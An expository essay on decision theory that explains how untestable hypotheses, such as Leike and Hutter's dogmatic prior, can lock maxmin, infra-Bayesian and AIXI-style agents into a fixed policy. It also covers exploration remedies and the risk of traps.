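# How untestable hypotheses in the prior shape the behavior of pessimistic agents

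## Pessimistic agents and hypotheses that no observation can settle

In decision theory, a pessimistic agent judges each course of action by the worst result it could bring under any hypothesis the agent takes seriously. Statisticians, economists and artificial intelligence researchers study such agents because worst-case reasoning provides a guarantee. If one of the hypotheses is true, the agent can expect to do at least as well as its worst case. But the agent's behavior depends on which hypotheses it considers. Observation usually corrects a bad set of hypotheses, since those that keep making wrong predictions lose their influence. However, observation can't favor a milder hypothesis over a more pessimistic one if both make exactly the same predictions, and an agent may never test a hypothesis if the only test is an act it can't undo. If either kind of hypothesis involves a disaster, a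 pessimistic agent may guard against that disaster forever.

### Agents, environments and priors

In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly acts and observes what follows. Its history is the record of its actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history, including histories that never occur. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after every history and action. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each complete history. A utility function scores each complete history from 0 to 1, unless an example gives other payoffs. Every policy $\pi$ therefore has an expected utility $\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$ in every environment $\mu$.

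A Bayesian agent does not know which environment it is in, so it gives each candidate environment a probability, or weight. The starting weights are its prior. After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability of that observation under that candidate, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates according to their weights.

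If the true environment has some positive weight in the prior, however small, the agent's predictions eventually come to match what it observes. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points out that this holds only for the policy the agent actually follows. Its beliefs about what another policy would have brought can stay wrong, which matters a great deal for pessimistic agents. If the true environment has no weight at all, accurate predictions are no longer guaranteed even for the policy the agent follows. Gelb's example is an agent that assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from independent tosses of one biased coin, when the flips actually run 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent puts the chance of another head at 2/3, but eight tails follow, and it never arrives at a good approximation of the sequence.

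### The maxmin rule

A pessimist drops the weighted average. It has a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, no probabilities over them, and it chooses

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

For each policy, the agent finds the environment in which that policy has the lowest expected utility, and then it chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest. The agent still averages over chance outcomes within each environment, so it does not plan for the unluckiest possible run of events.

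*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two slot machines. The agent knows only that the first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second pays out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities before every pull. The maxmin agent always picks the second machine because its lowest possible payout probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It would keep doing so even after a long run in which the first machine paid better, since nothing in its hypotheses ties the next pull to earlier ones. A Bayesian agent needs a prior, and its choice of machine depends on that prior (a uniform one also favors the second machine).

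The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s treated the choice of a statistical procedure as a game against nature and studied the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, which Wald had not done. An agent that satisfies their axioms behaves as though it had a set of priors and maximized the lowest expected utility over the set. The distinctive axiom concerns hedging. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, and there is a prize for naming the color of the next ball. A bet on either color may have no chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose the color wins half the time whatever the urn holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow an agent that is indifferent between the two bets to prefer the coin toss to both, whereas a Bayesian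 with the same indifference sees no gain in the toss. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" for the set of priors in these axioms, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, none of which the agent treats as more likely than another.

### Laws, Murphy and the infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built on this older work. The world is too complicated for any agent to have an exact description of it among its hypotheses, partly because the world contains the agent, so Kosoy and Appel let hypotheses be incomplete. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or law, constrains some aspects of the environment and leaves the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot.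 Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but only a set of probabilities can describe what the people in the house will do.

A law $\Lambda$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over histories. The agent values a policy under a law by the least favorable distribution in that set. Writers on the subject imagine an adversary, Murphy, who picks this distribution. Murphy stands for the minimum over the set and need not exist in the world.

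What separates an infra-Bayesian agent from a plain maxmin agent is that it has many laws and a prior over them. With weights $w_i$ on laws $\Lambda_i$, the value of a policy is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in \Lambda_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[U].$$

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes first taking the minimum within each hypothesis, then taking the ordinary average across hypotheses. If every law contains only one environment, the minimum has no effect and the agent is Bayesian.

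Gelb uses a betting story to argue that considering the worst case inside a law is useful. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes, and asks a bettor one of them. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the truth, expects to gain five cents and bets. But he has only one chance in four of being right on both questions, so three times in four Omega can choose a question he will get wrong, and Bob loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega selects the question. In the worst case, every bet then has a negative value, while refusing has a value of zero, so she refuses.

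Updating is harder for a pessimist than for a Bayesian. Kosoy points out that the obvious method, conditioning each distribution in the set on what the agent saw and then recomputing the worst case, makes the agent abandon its own plans. A good maxmin plan often accepts a poor result in one branch of events in order to do better in another. Once the agent is in the first branch and has updated, it no longer takes the other branch into account, so it has no reason to accept the poor result.

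A maxmin agent can abandon its own plan if it ignores outcomes that did not occur. Suppose a light turns red or green with equal probability, and the agent acts only after red. There are two possible environments. Green pays 1 in the first and 0 in the second. After red, going left pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second, while going right pays 0.4 in both. Before the light turns, the plan to go left has an expected value of 0.5 in either environment. The plan to go right is worth 0.7 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The agent plans to go left because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.2. If the light then turns red and the agent ignores what green would have paid, it compares a worst case of 0 for left with 0.4 for right, and goes right.

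The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording the value of the branch that did not occur. In place of a distribution $\mu$, the agent keeps a pair: the distribution multiplied by a scale $\lambda$, and an offset $b$. When it observes an event $L$, the pair changes as Aryal and colleagues set out:

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu\,1_L,\ \ b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-1_L)\,U]\big),$$

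where $1_L$ equals 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others. The first entry keeps only those histories that are still possible, without restoring their total probability to one, so that an environment which made the observation unlikely now carries a small scale. The second entry adds the utility that the agent would have collected, on average, in the histories it has just ruled out. A final rescaling applies to the whole set at once and does not alter any comparison. After the red light, the first environment carries an offset of 0.5 and the second an offset of 0. The agent again finds left worth 0.5 at worst and right 0.2, and it keeps to its plan.

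Unlike Bayes' rule, this rule makes the update depend on what the agent wants and on what it would have done in branches it will never see, because the offset contains utilities. An unobserved possibility can therefore keep affecting the agent's choices long after it could have occurred.

### Weighted mixture and union

An agent can combine several hypotheses in two ways. In a weighted mixture, it averages their worst-case values, weighted by their prior probabilities, as in the formula for $V(\pi)$. In a union, it pools everything the hypotheses allow into one unweighted set, and the worst hypothesis determines the value. Aryal and colleagues call the union a "Knightian mixture", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that has no probability.

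Suppose an agent can stay and receive a certain payoff of 0.5, or go. Under law A, going yields at least 0.8. Law B places no constraint on the payoff of going. The mixture gives law A weight 0.9 and law B weight 0.1.

| Action | Worst case under law A | Worst case under law B | Weighted mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The agent goes under the mixture and stays home under the union. Under the mixture, law B would need a weight above 0.375 to keep the agent at home. More generally, when utilities lie between 0 and 1, a law of weight $w$ can shift the comparison between two policies by at most $w$, so a far-fetched law with a tiny weight can change the decision only when the other laws rate the options almost equally. The union sets no such limit. Law B here allows everything that law A allows and more, so their union is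 just law B, and what the agent knew through law A no longer affects its choice.

Aryal and colleagues tested the benefits and drawbacks of the union using two slot machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent must find out which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better machine occasionally inflicts a loss of 1,000. The pessimist, an infra-Bayesian agent, had ordinary probabilities over which machine was better but held "safe" and "risky" as a union. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior put that share at 1 percent suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the pessimist. A Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well as the pessimist. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the pessimist's median regret, its shortfall from the best policy for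 someone who knew the world, was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian with a correct prior. The machines' average payouts differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so the pessimist's regret amounts to 99 pulls of the worse machine.

The pessimist in this experiment could not have learned to stop avoiding the better machine. The worse machine pays with the same probability in safe and risky worlds, so once the agent plays only that machine, its observations provide no evidence about whether the better one is dangerous.

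### What makes a hypothesis untestable

A hypothesis is untestable here if it predicts the same observations as a rival on every history the agent will reach, or can reach without irreversible loss. The histories an agent reaches depend on its policy, so one agent can easily distinguish two hypotheses that are untestable for another.

Bayes' rule shows what follows. Let two environments $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ start with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. After $t$ rounds of actions $a_k$ and observations $o_k$, the ratio of their weights is

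$$\frac{w_1(t)}{w_2(t)} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\ \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\mu_1(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}{\mu_2(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)},$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the history before round $k$. The agent's own action probabilities cancel, because it follows one policy whichever environment is real. If the two environments agree along that policy, every factor in the product is 1. Odds of one to 999 at the start are still one to 999 after a million rounds. Both weights may grow at the expense of other hypotheses, but neither gains on the other. A union has no weights to freeze, and there the scales $\lambda$ play a similar part: the same observations shrink both by the same factor, and neither environment drops out of the worst case on their account.

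Hypotheses can be untestable for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In the extreme case, no policy can distinguish two environments because they assign the same probabilities to all observations and rewards after every history and action. Which one is real then matters to the agent only if its utility depends on something it cannot observe. For example, a donor may pay for a well in a distant village and never hear whether anyone dug it. Anyone who cares about events after their own last observation is in the same position. Such an agent cannot settle the question by gathering more data or exploring more boldly.

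Some hypotheses can be tested only at the risk of permanent harm. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a pair of environments with two doors. In one, the left door leads to the best possible outcome in every later round and the right door to the worst. In the other, the doors are reversed. Going through a door reveals which environment the agent is in, but it also fixes the outcome of every later round. The wrong door is therefore a trap, meaning an action whose long-term damage cannot be undone. A class of hypotheses is learnable if one family of policies eventually does well whichever hypothesis is true. This pair is not learnable, because no policy does well in both environments. If the agent can also stay outside for a steady reward of 0.6, it will stay there forever under the maxmin rule over the two environments, because either door has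 a worst case of 0 and choosing a door at random guarantees only 0.5.

In the last case, a safe test exists but the agent's policy never makes it. Suppose a familiar machine pays 0.5 every round, and an unfamiliar one pays either 0.9 every round or 0.3 every round. One pull of the unfamiliar machine would settle which, and would lose at most 0.2 compared with the familiar one. Over 1,000 rounds, never trying the unfamiliar machine yields a total of 500. Trying it once and then keeping the better machine yields 900 if it is good and 499.8 if it is bad. An agent that holds the two possibilities as a union compares 500 with 499.8 and never pulls. Under a weighted mixture, a probability of about one in 2,000 that the machine is good is enough to make the agent try it. The agent with the union stays ignorant only because of how it combines its hypotheses.

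Broad priors contain hypotheses of all these sorts. AIXI is an idealized agent that weighs every environment in a very large computable class, and for any behavior, its prior includes an environment that punishes it. A narrower prior omits some of these environments, but a person has to choose which ones, and the agent's experience will never show whether that choice was right. How much of the agent's behavior, then, depends on its designer's decision to include or omit such hypotheses?

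## A Bayesian agent punished for leaving its policy

Even a Bayesian agent can spend its whole life avoiding a disaster that would never have happened, if its prior gives the disaster enough weight and makes it depend on an act the agent never performs. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

### AIXI and the universal mixture

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical ideal of general intelligence, with no limit on computing power. In each round $t$ it receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and discount weights $\gamma_t$ with a finite sum determine how much each round counts. After a history $h$ of $t-1$ rounds, the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is

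$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k .$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 (no further reward) and 1 (full reward in every remaining round).

AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can describe, including those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. It combines them in a universal mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$, in which every environment has a positive weight, and follows the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. The usual weights, $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, favor simple environments. Here $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. That length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, much as the length of software depends on the programming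 language. Someone therefore has to choose a machine, and that choice determines the prior.

Requiring the prior to be universal does little to restrict the choice of prior. Blending a universal mixture with any single environment from the class gives another universal mixture, because every environment still has some weight. One environment can therefore hold almost all the weight.

### The dogmatic prior

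Take any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. Leike and Hutter build an environment $\nu$ around it. As long as every action agrees with $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. After the first action that differs, $\nu$ returns a blank observation and a reward of 0, in that round and in every later one. They call this permanent zero "hell". The environment $\nu$ is a conditional threat, meaning an untestable hypothesis on which disaster follows only if the agent leaves a given policy. They then choose a small number $\varepsilon > 0$ and give the agent the prior

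$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The two weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows, and only their ratio matters. By the theorem, if the agent can reach a history $h$ by following $\pi$, and $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$, then the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$.

The proof starts with the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Since $\nu$ has copied $\xi$ all along, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, and Bayes' rule gives the threat a posterior weight of

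$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels out, so the weight never changes while the agent follows $\pi$. The agent still learns a great deal, because its predictions under $\xi$ improve with experience and $\nu$ copies them. But the agent can't learn whether $\nu$ or $\xi$ is right about the actions it avoids.

Now compare its options. Following $\pi$ is worth the same under $\nu$ and $\xi$, so its value under the blend is $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, which by assumption is more than $\varepsilon$. Any other action is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Its value under the blend is therefore at most

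$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threat has a weight of about 0.91 and the original mixture has the remaining 0.09. A deviation is worth at most about 0.09, even if the original mixture predicts full reward forever afterward. So the agent still does better to follow a policy that it expects to earn only 11 percent of the maximum reward.

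Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for every bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for every mistake. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ follows $\pi$ and earns a third of the possible reward, although guessing at random would earn half. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can keep an agent playing any slot machine that pays something on average.

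The agent leaves $\pi$ only when it expects little reward from staying. The theorem guarantees that the agent follows $\pi$ only in cases where it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the best alternative, ignoring the threat, is worth 0.8. Deviating is then worth about 0.073, and the agent will not leave until the value of $\pi$ has fallen at least that low. If there is no hell, deviating once removes the threat permanently, because anything other than a blank observation and zero reward refutes $\nu$ completely. This test is quick and harmless in most environments, but the agent assigns a probability of 0.91 to ending up in hell if it tries.

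An agent that cares only about its next reward is much harder to keep on $\pi$ by threatening punishment. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it looks only one step ahead. Such an agent expects almost no reward from a guess it has learned is wrong, so the theorem's condition fails at exactly the steps where $\pi$ guesses wrong.

The dogmatic prior deters a Bayesian agent from leaving $\pi$ by giving enough weight to the threat of punishment, as with law B in the earlier example of staying or going. If $\pi$ is worth $v$ and the best deviation would be worth $v'$ without the threat, the threat deters the agent only if its weight is above $1 - v/v'$. An agent that takes the minimum over its hypotheses is deterred as long as the threat is among them.

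### Every policy is optimal for some prior

The theorem has one gap, since $\pi$ might do so badly after some history that the agent leaves it. Leike and Hutter close this gap for any finite number of rounds. There are only finitely many histories in the first $k$ rounds, and $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, so a designer can set $\varepsilon$ below the smallest value. The agent then imitates $\pi$ for $k$ rounds whatever happens. Two policies that agree for $k$ rounds can differ in initial value by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, 44 rounds of imitation bring the difference below 0.01. So for any computable policy and any positive margin, some universal mixture makes AIXI perform within that margin of the policy in every environment. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of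 $m$ rounds, no margin is needed, because a finite table can store what any policy does in $m$ rounds. Every policy, computable or not, is then the only optimal one for some universal mixture.

The indifference prior makes every policy optimal. Like the dogmatic prior, it requires a fixed lifetime of $m$ rounds. Suppose the agent has two buttons, and for every world in the prior, the designer adds the same world with the buttons swapped, at equal weight. Both buttons then have the same expected result. To extend this to $m$ rounds, Leike and Hutter define a universal machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each round, and a 1 swaps the buttons in that round. The mixture weighs all $2^m$ patterns of swaps equally. What the agent learns about the buttons in one round doesn't help in the next, because each round has its own bit. The agent's actions therefore don't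 change the probability of any observation or reward, and its behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. This prior contains no threat, and it is more fragile than the dogmatic one because the machine has to fit the lifetime. If the agent lives longer than $m$ rounds, its later actions matter again.

These results undermine a well-known measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its average value across all environments in the class, weighted by the universal prior:

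$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi ,$$

where the values are those at the start, before any history. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, as long as the agent and the measure use the same mixture. If they use different mixtures, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure can be just as arbitrary as the agent. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal mixture gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes.

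Pareto optimality, another standard that AIXI meets, doesn't depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that in a class this broad, every policy is Pareto optimal. For another policy to dominate $\pi$, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. But the class contains an environment, which they call a "buddy environment", that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever after the action of $\pi$ and 0 forever after any other. $\pi$ does better there, so the other policy does not dominate it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because AIXI's behavior depends on the choice of machine.

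### Why a bad prior harms action more than prediction

The choice of machine matters much less to an agent that only makes predictions. Solomonoff induction, the forerunner of AIXI, predicts a sequence with a universal mixture but takes no actions. On any computable sequence of bits, its total number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters that complexity by at most a constant, the length of the compiler that lets one machine run the other's programs. A poor choice of machine therefore causes only a limited number of extra errors.

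AIXI has no such theorem, and the dogmatic prior shows why none is possible. The machine that defines this prior needs only about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, to run the original machine's programs, which is four bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Four bits raise the limit on a predictor's lifetime errors by only a small constant, but they can determine an agent's actions for as long as its policy yields a value above $\varepsilon$. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a wrong hypothesis loses weight each time it misses. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so a hypothesis that is wrong only about other actions need never lose weight.

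Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version of the construction that does not need $\nu$ to copy an entire mixture. For every environment $\nu$ in the class, Leike defines a twin $\rho_\nu$ that behaves like $\nu$ while the agent follows $\pi$ and sends the agent to hell when it deviates. He then moves a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin. As the agent follows $\pi$, it learns which pair fits its observations, but the odds within each pair never change because both twins predict the same observations. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that has learned everything else about its environment still gives odds of nine to one that deviating leads to hell. The construction also works for classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

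### Choosing a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no definition of "natural" that would exclude them. This makes it hard to dismiss such a prior on the grounds that nobody would choose it. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a definition by letting universal machines simulate each other at random, with shorter compilers more likely. He looked for the long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. A designer could instead require a machine with short compilers to and from some reference machine, but would then have to choose the reference machine.

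Requiring short compilers would not rule out dogmatism anyway. The compiler for the dogmatic machine takes four bits in one direction at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Its length in the other direction is roughly the complexity of the reference machine plus that of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and a simple policy such as "always do nothing" adds very little.

The reply has some force, since a Bayesian agent obeys the threat only if it gives the threat a great deal of weight. A prior that nobody designed around a policy might also contain about as many promises of heaven for leaving that policy as threats of hell, and the two would roughly cancel when the agent averages over its hypotheses. But no theorem guarantees that they cancel for AIXI.

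A designer can also leave permanent hells out of the class, for example by including only worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Hutter proved that in such a class the Bayesian agent approaches optimal behavior from any prior with positive weights, provided it looks further and further ahead over time. A patient agent can recover from any punishment and explore everything again. Leike warns that the result fails if the agent's horizon stays bounded, because a long punishment then deters it as well as an eternal one. With the discount factor of 0.9 used above, a punishment of 44 rounds without reward already removes more than 99 percent of the discounted reward the agent could lose to an eternal one.

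### Exploration, Thompson sampling and optimism

The remaining replies change how the agent acts rather than what it believes. A Bayesian agent explores only while it expects exploration to increase its reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that involves no threat. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to that round never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If it tries in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 percent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries the action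 again. If the action starts giving rewards in round 200, the agent never finds out. Laurent Orseau, who proved that this happens to Bayesian agents in general environments, called it the "good enough effect".

Several agents avoid this problem by exploring more. Their designers aim for asymptotic optimality, which means that in every environment in the class, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value still attainable from wherever the agent is. BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's work, achieves this on average over time. It ignores reward for a period whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and it lowers that threshold over time. A dogmatic prior can't keep such an agent on $\pi$, because a single departure would settle whether hell exists and is therefore very informative.

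Thompson sampling can make the agent leave $\pi$ by chance. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were real, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about one draw in eleven comes from the original mixture rather than the threat. If the best policy for the drawn environment departs from $\pi$, the agent departs too and learns whether the threat is real. Leike proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling tends to zero in every environment of the class.

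He also gives an example of how much reward this can lose. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 rounds, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 1 less in total than the best possible result. Thompson sampling tries the other machines until it finds the one that pays 1, and earns about 50 less.

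An optimistic agent, the opposite of a maxmin agent, acts on the most favorable hypothesis consistent with its observations. It ignores the threat of hell as long as leaving $\pi$ yields more reward than following it under some such hypothesis. Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed that optimistic agents can be asymptotically optimal, though Cohen and colleagues note that the guarantee covers a narrower set of environments.

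All of these remedies work well if mistakes are reversible. Leike proves that if an asymptotically optimal agent can always recover most of the value it has lost, and its discounting meets some mild conditions, its average regret per round tends to zero. Without recoverability, asymptotic optimality is a weak guarantee because it compares the agent only with the best it can still do. An agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward therefore counts as optimal.

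### Explorers and traps

Cohen and colleagues show that the danger is not just a matter of bad luck. They consider an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and assume the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. If some kind of situation keeps recurring, such an agent will carry out every computable course of action from it, for any fixed number of steps, infinitely often.

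The proof reverses the idea behind the dogmatic prior by rewarding the agent for leaving its policy instead of punishing it. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after a certain number of attempts. Now consider a world identical to the real one, except that one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. This world is computable and agrees with everything the agent will ever observe. In it, the agent would fall short of the best attainable value forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to pursue every possible reward of this kind, however small its weight, while a Bayesian agent can ignore those to which it gives little weight.

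Suppose a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some course of action has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent. An agent that tries everything takes that course again and again. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most about 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1 percent. With probability one, either the agent is eventually destroyed or the opportunities to destroy itself run out. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself must have lost most of its powers. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time, in which the opportunities may continue but become rare. BayesExp and Thompson sampling both try everything in the required sense, even if the real environment contains a heaven.

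Exploration therefore frees the agent from imaginary hells but also leads it into real ones. Until it explores, the agent's observations can be the same whether the hell is real or imaginary. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal. Given their theorem, the researchers consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worthwhile, and they propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor.

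The theorem applies only to agents whose prior rules out no computable environment. A designer can avoid the result by excluding some environments, but the agent's behavior then depends on which ones are excluded.

Recent theory has mostly accepted this dependence on the prior. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions, so that several such agents can model one another. They name the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may never act optimally, and suggest extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to reduce the problem. Their main guarantee is that their agents approach a state in which each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. A dogmatic agent also responds perfectly to its own beliefs, so this guarantee alone does not rule one out. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein,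 Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter and Legg, treat universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. They describe AIXI as optimal only on average under the universal prior, and note that it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

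## The same threat under worst-case reasoning

A threat that needs a large weight to deter a Bayesian agent can deter a pessimistic agent without being assigned a weight, depending on how the agent combines the threat with its other hypotheses. If the threat is a separate hypothesis in a weighted mixture, the pessimistic agent behaves much as AIXI does. If the threat belongs to a union of hypotheses, including it is enough to deter the agent.

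### Bayesian priors as a special case

An infra-Bayesian agent whose laws each contain a single environment is a Bayesian agent and updates by Bayes' rule. It keeps only one scaled distribution and one offset. The offset is the same whatever the agent does next, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. Aryal and colleagues checked this by running such an agent and a standard Bayesian agent on four problems with two slot machines, using the same uniform prior and random seeds. The two agents' regret curves were identical.

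A designer can therefore give the dogmatic prior to an infra-Bayesian agent unchanged. Leike and Hutter's theorem then applies, and the agent follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. So no theorem can guarantee good behavior from infra-Bayesian agents under all priors, because those priors include the dogmatic ones.

Kosoy developed the theory to address a different kind of dogmatism. In an interview with AXRP (2021), she describes Bayesian agents as dogmatically certain that the world has low computational complexity, because they can only work with hypotheses simple enough for them to compute. Laws remove this certainty by leaving parts of the world unspecified, but a designer can still put most of the prior's weight on a threat.

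### One threat in a union

Suppose the agent holds its hypotheses as a union. The worst-case counterpart of the dogmatic prior then has an elementary derivation using only the twin environments from Leike's thesis, though it is not a published theorem.

Take any set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments with rewards between 0 and 1, and any deterministic policy $\pi$. For each $\mu$ in $\mathcal{E}$, let $\rho_\mu$ be the twin that behaves exactly like $\mu$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 from the first deviation onward. Let $\mathcal{E}^{+}$ contain $\mathcal{E}$ and all the twins. Then for every policy $\sigma$, including those that randomize,

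$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{E}^{+}} V_\nu^{\sigma}\ \le\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{E}^{+}} V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

In other words, no policy has a higher worst case than $\pi$.

The twins cost $\pi$ nothing. An agent that follows $\pi$ never deviates, so it earns the same in $\rho_\mu$ as in $\mu$, and its worst case over $\mathcal{E}^{+}$ is the same number $v$ as its worst case over $\mathcal{E}$. Let $\mu^{*}$ be the environment in $\mathcal{E}$ where $\pi$ earns $v$. (If the set is infinite and has no single worst member, the same argument works with environments that come as close to $v$ as one likes.)

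In the twin $\rho_{\mu^{*}}$, any other policy $\sigma$ receives the rewards that $\pi$ would have received in $\mu^{*}$, with the same probabilities, until it first deviates from $\pi$. After that, $\sigma$ receives zero reward, while $\pi$'s rewards in $\mu^{*}$ would have been nonnegative. So $\sigma$ earns at most $v$ in this twin. A policy's worst case is at most what it earns in any one member of the set, so the worst case of $\sigma$ is also at most $v$, which completes the proof.

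The proof uses only the twin of $\mu^{*}$, so a designer who wants the agent to follow $\pi$ needs to add only one hypothesis to the union.

An agent knows for certain that a left machine pays 0.1 every round and a right machine pays 0.9, so the best reward it can guarantee is 0.9 a round. If its hypotheses also include the twin in which the left machine still pays 0.1 but one play of the right machine ends all reward forever, the right machine's worst case drops to 0 and the left machine's stays at 0.1. The agent then plays the left machine for the rest of its life and loses 0.8 a round if the threat is false. A Bayesian agent would do the same only if it gave the threat a probability above 8/9. If the left machine paid only 0.001, that probability would have to be almost 0.999, but the pessimist would still avoid the right machine, even if its designer considered the threat absurd.

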